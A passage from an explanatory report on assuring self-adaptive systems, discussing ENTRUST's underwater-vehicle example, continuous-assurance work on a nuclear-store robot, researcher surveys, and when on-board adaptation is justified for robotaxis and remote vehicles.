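Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, turned these ideas into a method called ENTRUST and tried it on a simulated underwater vehicle. The vehicle has three sensors that all measure the same property of the water, such as its salinity. In every 10 m it must take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements and spend no more than 120 joules on its sensors. If several settings meet both limits, it should choose the one with the lowest cost:

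cost = E + 200/v

where E is the sensors' energy use per 10 m and v is the speed in metres per second. If the vehicle can't find a suitable setting within two seconds, it must stop.

The number of accurate measurements in 10 m is roughly

N = (10/v) × Σ rᵢpᵢ

where the sum runs over the active sensors, rᵢ is the number of measurements a sensor takes each second, and pᵢ is the share that are accurate enough. At first the vehicle uses sensors 2 and 3, which each take four measurements a second, and travels at 2.8 m/s. Then sensor 3 degrades to one measurement a second.

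The monitor detects that the new rate differs from the stored one and starts an analysis. The analyser puts the new rate into a probabilistic model of the sensors and checks 147 settings (seven sensor combinations at 21 speeds each). It discards those that break a limit and picks the most efficient of the rest. The planner then puts the steps in order. The vehicle switches sensor 1 on, switches sensor 3 off, and speeds up to 3.2 m/s.

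The table shows why this choice is sensible. Its figures are calculated from the published rates and energy use, but leave out the energy for switching sensors on and off.

| Setting | Measurements per 10 m, accurate or not | Energy (J) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors 2 and 3 at 2.8 m/s, before the fault | 28.6 | 64 | 136 |
| The same setting after the fault | 17.9 | 42 | not allowed |
| Sensors 2 and 3 at 1.8 m/s | 27.8 | 65 | 176 |
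| Sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 m/s (chosen) | 28.1 | 77 | 139 |

After the fault, the old setting gives fewer than 20 measurements even if every one is accurate. Slowing down would probably also have worked, but the cost function penalises the lost time more than the extra energy that sensor 1 uses.

ENTRUST completes part of the proof before release and the rest after each adaptation. Before release, engineers use a model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach, to verify that the control loop never gets stuck and always plans a stop if the analysis takes more than two seconds. These results go into the safety case, which still lacks evidence about measurements and energy. After each adaptation, the vehicle adds this evidence for its current setting. It keeps every version of the safety case, so an investigator can later find out what evidence supported the setting in use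 at a given moment.

In a simulated mission of 2,100 seconds, the vehicle found a suitable setting after every fault and returned to the original one when the sensors recovered. If it had kept its first setting, it would have taken only 13, 15 and 7 accurate measurements per 10 m during the three faulty periods. The analysis took less than 1.5 seconds, or under 10 milliseconds per setting, but a more complicated machine would need much longer. With six sensors there would be 1,323 settings, and checking them all at 10 milliseconds each would take 13 seconds. Calinescu and colleagues put the practical limit of their current tools at hundreds of settings and point to faster methods of checking.

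The experiment took place entirely in simulation, and ENTRUST assumes that the requirements and the underlying vehicle are correct. It also corrects only the parts of the model that it monitors. In the example, the vehicle measures how often each sensor produces a reading, but takes the accuracy of those readings from a fixed model. If algae grew over sensor 2, the sensor might still deliver four readings a second, but all of them would be wrong. The analysis would then wrongly confirm that the vehicle met its requirements, and the safety case would be updated with that result.

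### Why road safety leaves little room for it

Koopman has doubts about relying on real-time adaptation when lives are at stake. His doubts are consistent with the upgrade standards in the previous section, under which makers assess a change beforehand and renew the safety argument. A car that retrained its own pedestrian detector overnight would skip both steps, so its safety argument would still describe the old detector.

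Continuous learning would also make tests harder to repeat. To find the cause of an incident by replaying it, engineers must restore the software exactly as it was. A car that learns continuously may behave differently on the second replay because it has learned from the first. Engineers can save a copy of the software before each change, but the version they test will still differ from the one on the road tomorrow.

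If every car learns from its own streets, the cars also end up with different software. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive 200 km a day. With shared software, the fleet covers the 11.5 million km from the section on testing in about 58 days, while a single car with its own version would need 157 years. Shared software also reveals faults sooner, because a fault that occurs every 50,000 km would appear about four times a day across the fleet but only once in 250 days in a single car.

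A bad change to one car harms fewer people than a bad release to 1,000 cars, but adapting each car separately can require far more changes. Suppose each change has a 1 in 10,000 chance of introducing a dangerous flaw, which lasts until the next change. The expected exposure is then the same whether all 1,000 cars get a shared release every four weeks or each car gets its own change every night: about 36 days of driving with a flawed car per year, across the fleet. But engineers would have to examine 365,000 nightly changes a year, compared with 13 shared releases. They could hardly give each nightly change the same scrutiny, so its chance of introducing a flaw would probably be higher.

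The most serious objection is that the system evaluates its own changes using the same sensors that may have caused the error. In the example of the parked van, a car that can only brake or drive on should brake if the chance of someone stepping out is above 0.001. Suppose the true chance on one street is 0.0012, but the car's camera misses 40 per cent of the people who step out. The car will then estimate the chance at 0.00072 and stop braking, and more driving will increase its confidence in that wrong estimate.

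Learning new behaviour is even riskier than updating a number, because the machine may have to try actions whose results it can't predict. Weyns and colleagues themselves list automatic learning as a source of uncertainty, since the system learns from limited and imperfect data. A trading program can learn from a bad trade, but a car can't safely learn to recognise children by trial and error, because it could hit a child.

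A system can still adapt in some ways. For example, a car can measure the diameter of its own wheels, and few people would want an engineer to approve each new estimate. Engineers know how much a tyre can wear, so before release they can check the car's behaviour over the whole range of possible diameters and make it reject any value outside that range.

### Choosing among verified options

The middle position extends this approach to larger changes. Engineers decide in advance what the machine may change, verify each option, and let the machine choose among the verified options. Weyns and colleagues describe one version, in which a model checker establishes a safe "envelope" of behaviour before release. During operation, the system only has to check that its next change keeps it within that envelope.

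Engineers can also do the difficult mathematics in advance and give the machine a formula. In the underwater example, they could derive the expression for N before the mission, so the vehicle would only have to insert the latest rates. The formula is quick to evaluate, but it may no longer apply if the vehicle's structure changes, for instance when someone fits a new kind of sensor.

In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose a framework that connects verification before release, monitoring in operation and revision after a change. Their example is a wheeled robot that visits four points in a nuclear store and measures the radiation at each. A safety controller uses two radiation thresholds to choose between three modes. In Patrol the robot drives at full speed, in Caution it slows down, and in Emergency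 Retrieval it halts until someone recovers it. In Caution and Emergency Retrieval, the controller ignores the operator's steering and speed commands so that nobody can override it by mistake.

One model checker examined all 209 states of the safety controller's model and showed that the model could not get stuck and always responded to the same inputs in the same way. A second tool calculated probabilities, such as the chance that the robot finishes its route or enters a forbidden area. Whenever engineers edit the properties the second tool checks, a program reruns the analysis and regenerates the corresponding part of the safety case.

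The framework would also attach a monitor to each claim that depends on operating conditions. If an assumption failed, or confidence in a claim fell below a threshold such as 0.95, the software would reopen the claim. After an upgrade, it would sort claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and engineers would renew the evidence according to its cost and importance for safety. But Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part used before release. They insert the links to future monitors by hand and leave the other two phases for later work, so the case study can't show whether the safety case would stay up to date while a robot is in use.

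The paper does show how a proof can establish less than intended. It says one formula guarantees that warning-level radiation always puts the robot into Caution mode. As printed, the formula requires only that at some point the robot is in Caution mode while the radiation is at warning level. A robot that reacted once and ignored every later warning would satisfy it. A separate check links each radiation reading to the correct speed, so the design may well be sound, but a reader of the safety case could easily rely on the first formula for a guarantee it doesn't provide.

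Verifying an option also doesn't show that it is the right one. Emergency Retrieval leaves the robot standing where it found dangerous radiation, and somebody may have to fetch it. In some rooms, it might be better for the robot to back out the way it came. Engineers have to judge that themselves, because a model checker only verifies that the robot halts as specified.

### What researchers in the field think

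*Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues, 2021) reports a two-part survey that is the best available evidence of opinion. In the first part, 52 of 53 participants said that engineers should deal with uncertainty both before release and during operation. Participants gave their reasons in their own words, and the researchers sorted them. In 33 of the 51 usable answers, participants said that engineers should prepare strategies at design time, and that the system should use them in operation while dealing with any remaining uncertainty.

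This result only partly supports the middle position. The researchers did not ask the 33 respondents whether a system should be limited to options verified in advance, and dealing with the remaining uncertainty could include inventing a new response. They invited people whose work they knew and advertised on the field's mailing list, so the sample consists of academics who build self-adaptive systems. Regulators or vehicle safety engineers might have answered very differently.

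In the second part, 36 of 51 participants (71 per cent) thought that self-adaptive systems could handle at least some unanticipated changes. The other 15 mostly argued that a system can't monitor a change nobody thought of, or can't respond to one it wasn't built for. *Understanding Uncertainty in Self-adaptive Systems* (Calinescu, Mirandola and colleagues, 2020), an earlier report on this part, gives more detail on how the optimists expected a system to react. Nine expected it to adapt its existing actions, and four expected it to create new ones, though they offered no clear method. Only three suggested a default safe action, which is what a safety engineer would probably try first.

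Even in this sympathetic group, 44 of the 51 named assurance, or proof that a system meets its requirements, as an open challenge for safety-critical systems such as driverless cars. More chose it than any other option. Hezavehi and colleagues report seven comments urging caution, including one that a learning system will not behave correctly in its initial phases.

### What the disagreement depends on

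Much of the dispute is about whether engineers can list the safe changes in advance. Engineers can easily verify three modes one by one, but 20 independent on/off settings have more than a million combinations. Even a list that covers every fault its designers imagined may lack the response that a new fault needs.

A car company could test this by freezing its list of changes at release and counting how many later problems one of those changes would have contained. Waymo's recalls suggest the results would be mixed. Waymo responded to floods and roadworks by keeping cars off certain roads, and engineers could have prepared and verified restrictions like these beforehand. The lasting repairs needed new software that wouldn't have been on any list. These are only a few well-publicised cases, so they can't give a reliable rate. For a remote vehicle, a separate team that hasn't seen the list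 could invent faults and run them in a simulator, since waiting for real ones would take too long and might mean losing the vehicle.

The positions also make different assumptions about whether engineers can keep up with changing conditions. Adaptation on board matters most when they can't. To find out whether they can, companies would have to record when an assumption failed, when it began to cause danger, and when a remedy arrived. Waymo restricted its whole fleet within a day of the San Antonio flood, which is fast enough for a weakness that causes trouble every few weeks but far too slow for a street that floods in minutes. Even a fleet with daily contact therefore needs some prepared responses on board, though engineers can design the new ones. An underwater vehicle that is out of contact for a month has to handle every problem itself during that time, unless it can stop safely.

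The more harm a wrong adaptation would do, the more evidence should be required before allowing the system to adapt. Suppose that stopping to wait for help has a loss of 20 for the underwater vehicle, a wrong adaptation has a loss of 100 because it destroys the vehicle, and a correct one has no loss. Adapting is then better if fewer than one adaptation in five goes wrong. For a robotaxi, suppose that avoiding a street until engineers respond also has a loss of 20, but a wrong adaptation kills someone, with a loss of 100,000. Adapting is then better only if fewer than one in 5,000 goes wrong. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in five takes 14 independent trials without a failure, while showing that it is below one in 5,000 takes about 15,000.

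A fleet could collect such trials by letting its cars propose changes without carrying them out. If 1,000 cars each made one proposal a day, engineers would have 15,000 in about two weeks. But many of the proposals would be alike, and they would need a simulator to judge what each would have led to. When a fleet can send its proposals to engineers every day, there is also less reason to let it act on them by itself.

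Regulators already consider how severe a failure could be. Calinescu and colleagues cite British rules that allowed some self-adaptation, including in flight management and collision avoidance, for unmanned aircraft that weigh up to 20 kg and stay within the operator's sight. A small aircraft can do less damage than a large one, and the operator can notice if it starts to behave strangely.

The right answer can therefore differ between two missions of the same machine. A poor choice of sensors spoils some data if the underwater vehicle is mapping salinity, but if it is searching a shipping lane for mines, it could miss one that sinks a ship weeks later. On that mission, the vehicle should at least mark any stretch it surveyed after an adaptation, so that its operators can check the evidence before they declare the lane safe.
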